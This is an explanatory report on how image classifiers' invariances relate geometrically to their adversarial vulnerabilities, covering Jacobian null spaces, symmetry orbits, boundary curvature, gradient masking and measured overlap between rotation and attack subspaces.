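# How a model's invariances and its adversarial vulnerabilities are geometrically related

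## What does it mean for a model to ignore a direction, and for an attacker to use one?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "cat" or "truck". Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which are functions with a very large number of values that training adjusts using labelled examples. A trained network responds strongly to some changes in a picture and hardly at all to others. If a photograph of a cat moves one pixel to the left, the label should stay the same, and a network is invariant to that shift if it does. Yet a carefully chosen change, too faint for a person to notice, can switch the label from "cat" to "truck". Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example, and a network is adversarially vulnerable when such changes are easy to find.

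Invariance and vulnerability both describe how a model's output responds to changes in its input, and they could be related in several ways. Attackers might use the changes that a network ignores, or only the changes it does not ignore. Or insensitivity to some changes might make others more dangerous. Much of the evidence comes from image classifiers of 2018 to 2023. Papers from those years use the word "invariance" for several different properties, so the definitions have to come first. For example, Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021) remark in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* that a neighbouring line of work has a quite different notion of invariance from their own.

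### Pictures as points, changes as directions

A computer stores a picture as a list of numbers. A colour image of n by n pixels needs 3n² numbers (*Geometric Deep Learning*, 2021), because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. The photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard test collection with ten classes, measure 32 by 32 pixels, so each needs 3,072 numbers. This list is a vector, which can be thought of as a point x in a space of 3,072 dimensions. A change to the picture is another list v of 3,072 numbers, and the changed picture is x + v. The change has a direction (the proportions in which the numbers move) and a length (how far they move overall).

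The network computes one score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one, and the argmax operation selects the class with the highest logit as the predicted label. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two highest logits tie. The predicted class's margin over a rival is its logit minus the rival's, which is positive when the predicted class's logit is higher and zero when the two tie.

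The boundary distance of x is the length of the smallest change that carries x across the boundary. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) compute this change as one step of a larger attack by looking for the shortest r such that x + r gets a different label from x.

### Gradients, Jacobians and singular values

The gradient of a single output, such as one logit, lists how fast that output changes as each input number changes. It points in the direction of steepest increase. The Jacobian J is the matrix whose rows are the gradients of all the logits, with one column per input number. A small change v to the input changes the logits by approximately J times v. This holds "to first order", meaning that it is exact for an infinitely small step and gets worse as the step grows.

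Take a toy picture with three pixels and a classifier with two classes, A and B, and suppose that the Jacobian at some input is this:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit A | 2 | 2 | 0.1 |
| Logit B | −2 | −2 | 0.1 |

Raising pixels 1 and 2 together, by a step of total length 1 (about 0.71 each), raises logit A by 2.83 and lowers logit B by 2.83, a combined change of length 4 in the logits. Raising only pixel 3 by 1 raises both logits by 0.1, a change of length 0.14. Raising pixel 1 and lowering pixel 2 by the same amount changes neither logit to first order.

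The singular value decomposition finds directions like these for any matrix. It produces a set of mutually perpendicular input directions, the right singular vectors ("singular vectors" from here on), ranked by how much the matrix amplifies them. The amplification factors are the singular values, here 4, 0.14 and 0. The directions with zero amplification make up the null space.

A matrix with three columns and two rows must have at least one null direction, and the same counting applies to real networks. A CIFAR-10 classifier with 3,072 inputs and ten logits has at least 3,062 mutually perpendicular null directions at every input where the Jacobian exists, however it was trained. *Neural Expansion* (2026) examined the Jacobian of a network's internal representation, where the number of classes does not limit the rank. In a CIFAR-10 network, more than 99.5% of the singular values were effectively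 zero, and only 10 to 15 were clearly different from zero.

An attacker who wants to change the label from A to B has to reduce the margin between their logits. In the toy example, the margin's gradient is (4, 4, 0), the first row minus the second. If A leads B by 0.4, lowering pixels 1 and 2 by 0.05 each makes the two logits equal. That change has a length of only about 0.07, and lowering the pixels any further flips the label. An attack direction is one along which a small step like this changes the model's decision.

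Here the attack direction is also the strongest singular vector (up to sign), but in general the two can differ. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) distinguishes them in networks that predict brain responses to images. Moving the input along the leading singular vector changes the whole list of outputs most, while an attack on a single output follows that output's own gradient. According to the paper, these first-order directions may be a poor guide where a network is strongly nonlinear.

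For a linear classifier, stability under small perturbations depends on the largest singular value, whereas invariance depends on the smallest one and on the null space, as *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) points out. In a general matrix, the largest singular value can vary independently of the other two. For example, if we multiplied the first two columns of the toy Jacobian by a hundred, the change that raises pixel 1 and lowers pixel 2 would still have no effect.

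### Symmetries, orbits and equivariance

A symmetry is a transformation that leaves a property of interest unchanged. Which transformations qualify depends on the task. Shifting a cat within an image doesn't change what the object is, so shifts are symmetries of object recognition. *Geometric Deep Learning* notes that reflection is a symmetry for tissue slides but may not be for road signs, because mirroring a sign can change its meaning.

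The symmetries of a task form a group. This means that applying one symmetry after another gives a symmetry, doing nothing counts as a symmetry, and every symmetry has an inverse that undoes it. *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Bronstein, 2025) illustrates this with the rotations of a square by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. Two quarter turns make a half turn, and the 270-degree turn undoes the 90-degree one. These rotations combine like the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3 when you add them and keep the remainder after dividing by 4.

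Circular shifts of a four-pixel signal also have this structure. In a circular shift, a value that leaves one end of the signal comes back in at the other. Let x be the signal (1, 0, 0, 0). In the convention of Singla and colleagues, repeatedly shifting x by one place gives (0, 0, 0, 1), (0, 0, 1, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), and then x again. The orbit of x is the set of all points that the group can reach from x, and here it has four members.

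A function is invariant under a group of transformations if transforming the input leaves the output unchanged. It is equivariant if transforming the input transforms the output in a matching way. Invariance is the special case of equivariance in which the matching transformation leaves the output as it is. Convolutional networks, the standard image networks of the 2010s, contain both. Their convolutional layers slide the same small filter over the whole picture, so shifting the picture shifts the layer outputs equally, apart from effects at the edges. A final pooling step then combines all positions into one summary, which discards the location. A program that outlines a cat should stop before that step, because the outline has to move with the cat.

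Unlike the four shifts, rotations by small angles form a continuous family. As the angle grows from zero, the picture traces a curve through pixel space, and the curve's starting direction is the rate at which each pixel value begins to change. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, use this direction to measure how far a network departs from a symmetry. They differentiate the output with respect to the angle, at angle zero, after undoing any rotation that the output should have. A classifier's logits should not change, so for them this derivative is the Jacobian multiplied by the curve's starting direction. The result is zero if the invariance is exact.

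In practice, a network's invariance to rotations and shifts is seldom exact. A pixel grid cannot hold a slightly rotated picture exactly, so software must interpolate between pixels. Inside the network, detail too fine for the grid turns into false coarse patterns (aliasing), which do not rotate or shift by the right amount.

### Four senses of "ignored"

In the sense closest to everyday usage, a model ignores an input direction if moving along it does not change the output to first order. These zero-response directions make up the null space of the Jacobian, so they generally differ from one input to the next, and the output is guaranteed to stay nearly constant only for tiny steps.

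Some networks also ignore certain directions completely, so adding a pattern made of those directions to any picture, at any strength, has no effect on the output. A vision transformer cuts a picture into square patches and applies the same linear map to each. In one common model, ViT-base with patches of 32 by 32 pixels, the map compresses 3,072 numbers to 768. In *Approximate Nullspace Augmented Finetuning for Robust Vision Transformers*, Liu, Singh and colleagues (2024) find 2,304 dimensions per patch that the map sends to zero. With patches of 8 by 8 pixels, the map takes in only 192 numbers, and no such directions remain.

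It also matters which output has to stay the same. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes between inputs that share the same activations at an inner layer, the same logits, or only the same label. Each condition is looser than the one before. *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues, 2023) uses level sets, the sets of inputs to which a model assigns the same probability for a given class. In the toy example, raising pixel 3 moves both logits equally, so the logits change but the probabilities and the label don't.

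An orbit direction is the direction in which a symmetry moves a particular input, so it varies from input to input. For small rotations, it is the starting direction of the curve described above. For the four-pixel signal, which shifts in whole steps, the natural counterpart is the shifted signal minus the original, (0, 0, 0, 1) − (1, 0, 0, 0) = (−1, 0, 0, 1).

With whole-step shifts, an orbit direction need not be a zero-response direction, even if the model is perfectly invariant. Suppose a model's only output is the sum of the squared pixel values. It gives 1 for both the original signal and the shifted one, but ½ for their midpoint, (½, 0, 0, ½). The output starts to fall as soon as the signal moves toward its shifted version, because invariance to whole-step shifts doesn't require the output to stay constant between the two signals. Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Symmetry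 and Robustness*, split any perturbation into a part along the orbit and a part perpendicular to it. This makes most sense for continuous symmetries.

A fixed direction is a vector that the symmetry leaves unchanged. For circular shifts, this is the constant signal (1, 1, 1, 1), a uniform change of brightness. It is perpendicular to the orbit direction (−1, 0, 0, 1), because multiplying their matching entries and adding the results gives −1 + 0 + 0 + 1 = 0. The same holds for any signal, because a shift moves values around without changing their total, so the difference between the shifted signal and the original always sums to zero.

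Calling a fixed direction "ignored" is therefore risky, because the shift leaves the vector unchanged but the model may still respond strongly to that vector. For example, a model that outputs the sum of the pixels is perfectly shift-invariant, yet adding (1, 1, 1, 1) to the input raises its output by 4.

A direction is data-empty if the training data do not vary along it. If the last two pixels were equal in every training signal, then (0, 0, 1, −1) would be data-empty. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, study the case in which all the data lie in a linear subspace and the data-empty directions are those perpendicular to it. Real images only approximate this case. In CIFAR-10, 216 of 3,072 directions account for 95% of the variance, and the other 2,856 account for the remaining 5%. We can find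 such directions from the training data alone, but we have to test a trained model to learn whether it responds to them.

### Two kinds of adversarial example

To decide whether a model's answer is wrong, the literature compares it with the answer of an oracle, an idealised judge that assigns every input its true label. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, also let the oracle return a "garbage class" for inputs that deserve no label, such as a scribble in a task about digits. In experiments, people serve as the oracle.

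The model classifies an input x correctly, and x* is a changed version of x at most ε away. We write f for the model's label and O for the oracle's.

- x* is a sensitivity-based adversarial example if f(x*) ≠ f(x) although O(x*) = O(x). The true label is the same and the predicted label differs.
- x* is an invariance-based adversarial example if f(x*) = f(x) although O(x*) ≠ O(x), and O(x*) is not the garbage class. The true label differs and the predicted label is the same.

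Jacobsen and colleagues (2018) call a change semantic if it alters the oracle's label and a nuisance if it does not. A sensitivity-based attack uses a nuisance change that alters the model's answer, as with the cat that becomes a "truck". An invariance-based attack instead uses a semantic change that leaves the model's answer the same. Tramèr and colleagues show an example in which changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, but a model with too much invariance still classifies it as a 3.

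The same picture can be a sensitivity-based or an invariance-based adversarial example, depending on which picture the attacker starts from. Suppose that people read a picture as a 3 and the model reads it as a 5. If the attacker started from a real 3 that the model gets right, the picture is a sensitivity-based example, because the correct label is unchanged but the prediction is different. If the attacker started from a real 5 that the model gets right, it is an invariance-based example, because the correct label is different but the prediction is unchanged. Without a limit on distance, one can always choose a convenient starting picture, so Tramèr and colleagues impose a limit. Otherwise, an attacker could start from an 8 and submit any other digit that the model already mistakes for an 8.

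The limit ε is a norm budget, and what it allows depends on how one measures length. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line length, the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number, and the ℓ0 norm counts how many numbers change. These norms can give very different values for the same change. Changing all 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 picture by 0.1 gives an ℓ∞ norm of 0.1 and an ℓ2 norm of about 5.5, while changing one number by 1 gives 1 for both.

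In sensitivity-based attacks, researchers usually do not ask people to relabel each attacked picture. They use the budget in place of the oracle, assuming that any change within it is too small to alter the true label. Whether this holds depends on the size of the smallest change that would turn x into a valid member of another class, which Tramèr and colleagues write as ε*(x). This is the oracle's counterpart to the boundary distance, because it measures how far x lies from the true boundary rather than the model's. While the budget is below ε*(x), no invariance-based example of x can lie within it.

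Each attack so far was designed for one input. A universal perturbation is a single fixed change that alters the model's decision on many inputs. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues define it formally as a vector v with norm at most ξ such that, for a picture x drawn at random, the model labels x and x + v differently with probability at least 1 − δ. For large photographs with an average ℓ2 norm of about 50,000, they set ξ to 2,000, or 4% of that average. Orbit directions, unlike fixed directions, vary from picture to picture, so no single orbit direction is an obvious candidate for v.

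Checking whether ignored and attacked directions coincide often means comparing whole subspaces, which can be done with principal angles. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. Each later one is the smallest angle between directions perpendicular to those already found. If every principal angle is 90 degrees, the subspaces do not overlap. *Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2017) uses principal angles to compare subspaces from two networks, with the angles between random subspaces as a baseline. The baseline is necessary because large subspaces overlap simply because of their size. In 3,072 dimensions, for example, a null space of 3,062 dimensions must share a direction with any subspace of 11 or more dimensions.

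Whether attackers use the directions that a model ignores therefore depends on the sense of "ignored" and the kind of attack. A finding about small rotations, which move each picture in its own direction, may not apply to a brightness change that is the same for all pictures, or to patterns that no training picture contains. A change that is useless for one kind of attack may also be what the other kind requires.

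## Can the same direction be both ignored and attacked at the same input?

A direction can't be both ignored and attacked for infinitely small steps, if "ignored" means that moving along it leaves the output unchanged to first order. Such a direction is perpendicular to the one that changes the output fastest. Real attacks take finite steps, and for those the answer depends on how quickly the gradient changes direction as the input moves.

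### The proof

Write F for the margin between the predicted class and a rival. Let γ(t) be a smooth curve of inputs along which F keeps the same value c, so that F(γ(t)) = c for every t. Differentiating both sides with respect to t gives

∇F(γ(t)) · γ′(t) = 0.

Here ∇F is the gradient of F and γ′(t) is the direction of the curve at t. Their dot product (matching entries multiplied, then added) is zero, so they are perpendicular. Balasubramanian and colleagues point out that this holds for every curve inside a level set, so the gradient is perpendicular to the whole level set. If the gradient is nowhere zero on the level set, the level set is a surface with one dimension fewer than the input space. For CIFAR-10 pictures, that is 3,071 dimensions.

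A small step v changes F by about ∇F · v, which is the product of the gradient's length, the step's length and the cosine of the angle between them. For a fixed ℓ2 length, F falls fastest when v points directly against the gradient, and a step at 90 degrees to the gradient doesn't lower F to first order.

The attacker can still choose among several directions, because any direction less than 90 degrees from the steepest descent lowers F. Such a direction can consist mostly of change that F ignores. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) calculate how many mutually perpendicular unit steps can each achieve at least a fraction α of the steepest possible change. The answer is 1/α², rounded down and capped at the number of input dimensions. With α = 0.2, there can be 25 such directions, each with 4% of its squared length along the gradient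 and 96% in directions that F ignores. If the boundary is flat, reaching it along one of these directions takes five times the shortest distance.

The same argument covers all the logits at once. If v lies in the null space of the Jacobian J, then Jv = 0, so v is perpendicular to every row of J and therefore to every weighted sum of the rows. These sums make up the row space. The gradient of a margin is one row minus another, and by the chain rule, the gradient of any smooth loss computed from the logits is also a weighted sum of rows, so both gradients are perpendicular to v. In the toy Jacobian of the previous section, the dot product of the null direction (1, −1, 0) and the margin's gradient (4, 4, 0) is 4 − 4 + 0 = 0.

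Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues (2018), in *The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric*, use this structure to build an attack. They look for the small step that most changes the output probabilities as a whole. To a good approximation, the direction of that step is the top eigenvector of the matrix G = Σ pᵢ gᵢ gᵢᵀ, where pᵢ is the probability of class i and gᵢ is the gradient of the loss for that class. (An eigenvector is a direction that a matrix only stretches, and its eigenvalue is the stretch factor.) A direction perpendicular to every gᵢ has an eigenvalue of zero, so this attack does not move the input along it.

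The right angle depends on measuring length with the ℓ2 norm. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the best first-order step moves every pixel by the full allowance, up or down according to the sign of the gradient at that pixel. If the loss has the gradient (4, 1), that step points along (1, 1), which is not perpendicular to the ignored direction (1, −4). Part of the step therefore lies along the ignored direction, but that part doesn't change the loss to first order.

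If a model is exactly invariant under a continuous symmetry such as rotation, every logit is constant along the curve of rotated pictures, so the direction of that curve (the orbit direction) is perpendicular to the gradient of every margin. For small shifts, *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2017) gives the orbit direction as the rate at which brightness changes across the picture, from left to right or from top to bottom. Rotations and the two kinds of shift give at most three independent orbit directions per picture, so exact invariance to all of them still leaves at least 3,069 of the 3,072 dimensions open to attack.

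### Curvature and finite steps

A classifier with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, can have the margin f = 1 − x₁ − 100x₂². At the origin, f is 1 and its gradient is (−1, 0), so changing x₂ has no first-order effect on f. But the decision boundary, where f = 0, is only 0.1 away along x₂, because 100 × 0.1² = 1, compared with 1 away along x₁.

A step of length t lowers f by t along x₁, the gradient direction, and by 100t² along x₂, the ignored direction. The gradient direction is the better attack for steps shorter than 0.01, and the ignored direction is better for longer ones. The nearest boundary point is about (0.005, 0.0997), at a distance of 0.0999. Fawzi and colleagues note that the smallest perturbation always meets the boundary at a right angle. It need not be perpendicular to the level set at its starting point, and in this example the gradient turns by 87 degrees between the two points.

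Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, prove bounds on the boundary distance when the loss is quadratic near the input. Let g be the gradient's length and c the rise in loss that causes a misclassification. Let ν be the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how fast the gradient changes. The boundary distance is then at least

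(g/ν) × (√(1 + 2νc/g²) − 1).

The upper bound has the same form, but replaces g with the gradient's component along the most curved direction. If we take 1 − f as the loss in the example, then g = 1, c = 1 and ν = 200. The lower bound is 0.095, and the upper bound tends to 0.1 as the gradient's component along x₂ goes to zero. A first-order estimate would put the boundary at a distance of c/g = 1.

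An attacker who starts exactly at the origin and follows the gradient moves along x₁ and misses the nearer boundary. If the attacker starts 0.01 away along x₂ instead, the gradient is (−1, −2), which points mainly along x₂. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that takes many small gradient steps within a fixed distance of the input, often begins with a small random shift, which avoids this problem.

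Orbits also curve, so even exact invariance doesn't make a straight step along an orbit direction harmless. Suppose a classifier's output depends only on the input's distance from the origin of a plane, which makes it invariant to every rotation about that point. The input is (1, 0), and the boundary is a circle of radius 1.1 centred on the origin. An outward step of 0.1 reaches the boundary. The orbit direction at this input is (0, 1), and a straight step of length t along it ends at radius √(1 + t²), so it reaches the boundary when t = √0.21, or about 0.46. Rotating the input would keep it at radius 1, but the straight step leaves the orbit.

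This loophole matters less as perturbations get smaller. If the boundary is at radius 1.01, the radial step is 0.01 and the tangent step is about 0.14, so the tangent route is 14 times as long instead of 4.6 times. If the boundary is inside the orbit, at radius 0.9, no tangent step reaches it, because tangent steps only increase the radius. In the first example, by contrast, the coefficient 100 could have been any number, because symmetry fixes how the orbit bends but puts no such limit on ignored directions that are not orbit directions.

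### How curved are trained networks?

Comparing one-step with many-step attacks gives a practical measure of how reliable the gradient at the original picture is. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attacked a ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, allowing each pixel to change by up to 4 on a scale from 0 to 255. A single gradient step lowered accuracy to 38.0%, while PGD with 20 steps lowered it to 0.2%. After they trained the network further on attacked pictures, the figures were 61.0% and 56.9%. The gradient at the original picture therefore misses a good deal about the normally trained network, even for changes this small, but much less about the network trained on attacked pictures.

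Most directions are still harmless. Fawzi and colleagues (2017) measured how the boundary curves at the point nearest each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. In both networks they tested, it was almost flat along most directions and clearly curved along a few. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) argues that a flat direction cannot materially affect class membership, because moving a picture parallel to a flat boundary brings it no closer to that boundary.

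Distances along random directions fit this description. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) prove that a perturbation in a random direction typically has to be about √d times as large as the smallest perturbation that reaches a flat boundary, where d is the number of input dimensions (about 55 times for CIFAR-10). The result also holds for boundaries with some curvature, but the sufficient condition is strict. For a single random direction, the curvature times the distance to the boundary has to be below 0.2/d, divided by a further constant. Their estimates nevertheless closely matched experiments on trained networks.

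An attacker doesn't choose directions at random, so the few curved ones matter most. In the example with f, the most curved direction was exactly perpendicular to the gradient. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the cosine of the angle between the loss gradient and the loss's most curved direction in their CIFAR-10 network. It averaged 0.43 (about 65 degrees), compared with about 0.02 for two random directions, and rose to 0.90 after the extra training on attacked pictures. The gradient therefore partly reveals the most curved direction. I would not read too much into the alignment, since some of it comes from the loss function. Even for a perfectly linear two-class model, the usual cross-entropy loss curves, but only along the gradient.

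The newest measurements suggest that successful attacks can lie largely in ignored directions. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) searched for the shortest change that alters the label of each of 100 CIFAR-10 test pictures, then for the shortest one perpendicular to it, and so on. They found 50 such directions for every picture, which was the most they looked for. In the normally trained network, a change of ℓ2 length 0.25 lowered accuracy from 95% to 2% along the first direction and to 10% along the tenth.

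A ten-class model has nine margins at a given picture, and their gradients span at most nine dimensions. Fifty perpendicular directions cannot fit into nine dimensions, so on average at least 82% of their squared length (1 − 9/50) lies in directions that leave every margin unchanged to first order. Each of the fifty can still change some margin to first order. But if the network were exactly linear and the search exact, the search would find at most nine directions, apart from complications at the limits of the pixel range. Tramèr and colleagues (2017) had earlier found an average of 44 directions per picture for one network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Paiton and colleagues object that clipping pixel values to the valid range left those directions no longer perpendicular, and they found no exactly perpendicular pair in the 100 pictures they checked.

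Paiton and colleagues also measured curvature at the boundary points. The boundary curved more within the attack directions than within random ones, and adversarial training (training on attacked pictures) flattened it. On average, the boundaries of normally trained networks bent away from the picture, which makes a typical sideways step safer than it would be with a flat boundary. But at every point, the boundary bent toward the picture in some directions. At the nearest boundary point, it can bend this way only so sharply, because the radius of the bend has to exceed the boundary distance, or another point would be nearer.

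The paper disputes the curvature formulas in earlier work after testing them on spheres of known curvature. One formula scales the gradient to unit length. Its reported errors are exactly what one extra zero in the list of curvatures would produce, so its values along the surface look right. Fawzi and colleagues (2017) print a version without that scaling, which is correct only if the gradient already has length one. Their exact values are therefore less reliable than their general finding that a few directions are strongly curved, which the later measurements support.

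### A direction ignored at one input may matter at another

The proof compares a direction with the gradient at a single input. For f = 1 − x₁ − 100x₂², f ignores the direction (0, 1) at the origin, but at (0, 0.05) the gradient is (−1, −10), so the same direction is close to the steepest one. Similarly, for the rotation-invariant classifier, the vector (0, 1) is the orbit direction at the input (1, 0), but at the input (0, 1) it points straight at the boundary.

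This doesn't help someone attack a single picture with a very small change, but it matters for universal perturbations, because the same vector can fool the model on some pictures and fail on others. The exceptions are the patch patterns that some vision transformers discard from every picture. Such a pattern alone can't fool the model, regardless of curvature or step size.

### When a zero gradient is misleading

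A model may also be sensitive to small perturbations even when its measured gradient is zero. Researchers use the term gradient masking for cases where adversarial examples exist but the gradient is useless for finding them. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) gives a simple example, in which a function in front of a vulnerable network rounds each pixel to one of 255 steps per unit. The model's output is then flat around almost every input and jumps only where the rounding changes, so its gradient is almost always zero. The network still receives nearly the same picture and remains nearly as easy to fool. A robustness score based on sampled gradients, such as CLEVER, would treat the model as constant.

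Ordinary computer arithmetic can have the same effect without deliberate rounding. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) studies networks that distinguish filled from empty bubbles on ballots. For one undefended network, the computed loss gradient was exactly zero at the first attack step on all 1,000 test images. The network was so confident that 32-bit arithmetic rounded its probabilities to exactly 1 and 0, and the cross-entropy gradient is zero when the probabilities match the correct answer.

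The same network design, trained on a harder dataset with marginal marks, kept about 64% accuracy under an attack on the cross-entropy loss, even when the attack could change pixels to any value. When the researchers attacked the difference between the logits instead, accuracy fell to 0% at a budget of 4/255. Rounding had made the loss flat, but the logits were still sensitive.

Masking was common among early defences. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that seven of nine defences from one machine learning conference relied on it. They broke six of the seven completely and the seventh partially. To attack defences that used rounding or similar steps, they ran the model as usual but computed derivatives as if those steps returned their input unchanged.

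They also list warning signs. For example, random search may find adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none, or a larger budget may not make the attack more successful, as happened with the ballot classifiers. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) found the same problem in a much later defence, whose loss surface was "spiky" and full of local minima.

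Attacks that don't use computed gradients offer a further check. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) estimates gradients from the model's outputs at nearby points. This attack should do worse than PGD if the true gradients are informative, and it did on every model except one with a Laplace kernel. The study concludes that this model's gradients were masked.

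## Do measured invariant directions and attack directions overlap?

Invariant directions and attack directions barely overlap in the most direct measurement so far. *On Universalized Adversarial and Invariant Perturbations* (Kamath, Deshpande and Subrahmanyam, 2020) compared "invariant directions", the shared directions in which small rotations move many CIFAR-10 pictures, with attack directions, the directions of a network's gradients that many pictures share. It found the two sets nearly perpendicular.

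The proof in the previous section doesn't guarantee this result. It compares the orbit direction and the gradient at the same input, whereas this experiment combines directions from many inputs, and the subspaces they span can overlap completely. In that section's rotation-invariant classifier, for example, the orbit directions from inputs all around a circle span the whole plane, and so do the gradients.

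### The rotation experiment

Kamath and colleagues rotated each of 100 pictures by 2 degrees and computed the difference between the two versions. They stacked the differences as the rows of a matrix, whose top singular vectors are the patterns the differences have most in common. They did the same with the loss gradients at test pictures. The top five singular vectors of each matrix span a five-dimensional subspace, so there are five principal angles between the two subspaces.

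They did this for a ResNet-18 and a rotation-equivariant version of it. Neither is built to be invariant to small rotations, so both must learn that invariance from rotated training images.

To test whether the network ignores the rotation patterns, the researchers added the strongest one to test pictures at increasing ℓ2 norms. The error rate stayed nearly flat and below 20%, even at a norm of 50. A universal attack (the top singular vector of 100 gradients) produced an error rate of about 40% at norm 10 on the standard network. Rotation invariance doesn't guarantee a nearly flat error rate, because adding a fixed pattern to a picture doesn't rotate it.

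The norm of 50 is surprisingly large. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as in the paper's appendix, it corresponds to a root-mean-square change of 0.9 per pixel value, almost the full range. The experiments may have used rescaled pixels, as many training programs do. Rescaling would alter how large a change a norm of 50 represents, but not the contrast with the attack if both were measured on the same scale.

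### How much overlap would chance produce?

Small random subspaces of a large space are usually nearly perpendicular, so an angle of 89 degrees is not strong evidence of separation. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025), which compares directions inside language models, reports an average principal angle of 88.7 degrees between random low-rank subspaces in about 4,000 dimensions.

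The sum of the squared cosines of the angles is easier to compare with chance. For two five-dimensional subspaces, it runs from 0 (no overlap) to 5 (identical). According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the squared cosines for two random k-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space average k/d, so their sum averages k²/d. With k = 5 and d = 3,072, the average sum is 25/3,072, or about 0.0081.

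| Subspaces compared | Principal angles (degrees) | Sum of squared cosines |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 88.65, 88.92, 89.53, 89.83, 89.99 | 0.0010 |
| Rotation-equivariant network | 88.97, 89.32, 89.60, 89.82, 89.91 | 0.0005 |
| Random subspaces | smallest typically about 86 | 0.0081 on average |

The angles for the two networks come from Kamath and colleagues, while the sums and the random row are this report's calculations. The overlap is about one eighth of the chance level for the standard network and about one fifteenth for the equivariant one. Random subspaces would be this far apart in less than one in a million draws. The paper's appendix gives the number of dimensions as 1,024, which leaves out the colour channels. Using that number would raise the chance level to 0.0244 and widen the gap.

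The two subspaces therefore avoid each other more than random ones do. It is less clear that learning to ignore rotations is the reason.

### Smooth patterns and rough patterns

The shared rotation patterns are probably smooth. For MNIST, Kamath and colleagues show the top five as images and compare them to steerable filters, which are smooth, oriented patterns. The gradients of ordinary networks often look more like noise. A smooth pattern and a noisy one are nearly perpendicular regardless of what the network has learned, because the noisy pattern's rapid ups and downs cancel out when multiplied by the smooth pattern's slowly changing values and summed.

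This could explain the result, but only if the gradients are very rough, with less smooth structure than white noise, which has equal strength at every level of detail. If the gradients were like white noise, the expected overlap would equal chance however smooth the rotation patterns were. Suppose that the rotation patterns lie entirely in the smoothest quarter of the directions (768 of 3,072), which contains only 3% of the gradients' squared length, compared with 25% for white noise. If nothing else related the patterns and the gradients, the expected sum would be 25 × 0.03/768, or about 0.0010, the same as for the standard network.

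Gradients might also be misaligned with realistic changes in general, not just with rotation. *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) measured the angle between loss gradients and the tangent space of the image manifold (the directions in which a picture can change slightly and stay realistic), and found that they were often misaligned. A slightly rotated photograph is still realistic, so rotation directions should lie roughly in this tangent space.

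An untrained network would make a good control because it has the same architecture and receives the same pictures but has learned nothing about rotations or classes. If its gradients were just as far from the rotation patterns, training could not be the cause, but if their overlap with the patterns were close to chance, training would be the likely explanation. A second control could replace the gradients with random patterns that have the same mix of smooth and rough detail.

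Training networks on progressively larger rotations would also help test whether learned invariance pushes the subspaces apart. If it does, the angles between them should move towards 90 degrees as the rotations get larger. Kamath and colleagues suggest such a study as future work, but report only one set of angles for each network. The equivariant network's smaller overlap is weak evidence for the idea, because it comes from a comparison of only two networks.

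### Rotation training and stronger universal attacks

The network's invariance and its vulnerability rose together, even though the subspaces barely overlap. When Kamath and colleagues trained the standard network on pictures rotated by up to 180 degrees in either direction, the error rate on unrotated test pictures under the universal attack at norm 10 rose from about 40% to about 50%. The error rate rose by more in the equivariant network, and the results on MNIST were similar.

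These error rates include pictures that the network gets wrong without any attack. Kamath and colleagues prove that the error rate under attack is at most the share of predictions the attack changes plus the error rate without an attack, so including these pictures matters little for accurate networks. But if rotation training made a network less accurate on upright pictures, that would account for part of the ten-point increase.

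Attacks can get stronger while the subspaces stay nearly perpendicular. Principal angles depend only on the directions of the gradients, so rotation training could strengthen attacks by lengthening the gradients without changing the angles. A universal attack also benefits when the gradients at different pictures point in similar directions, which can happen while all of them stay perpendicular to the rotation patterns.

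The increase may not occur with other attacks or other ways of making a network invariant. Wang and colleagues report that networks combining rotation- and scale-equivariant layers were more accurate under attack than standard networks, even without adversarial training.

### Attacks along the directions used for classification

In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) argue that attacks use the same directions as the network uses to classify ordinary pictures. The directions they treat as ignored are those along which the decision boundary is flat on average over many pictures. These are different from orbit directions and from zero-response directions at one picture.

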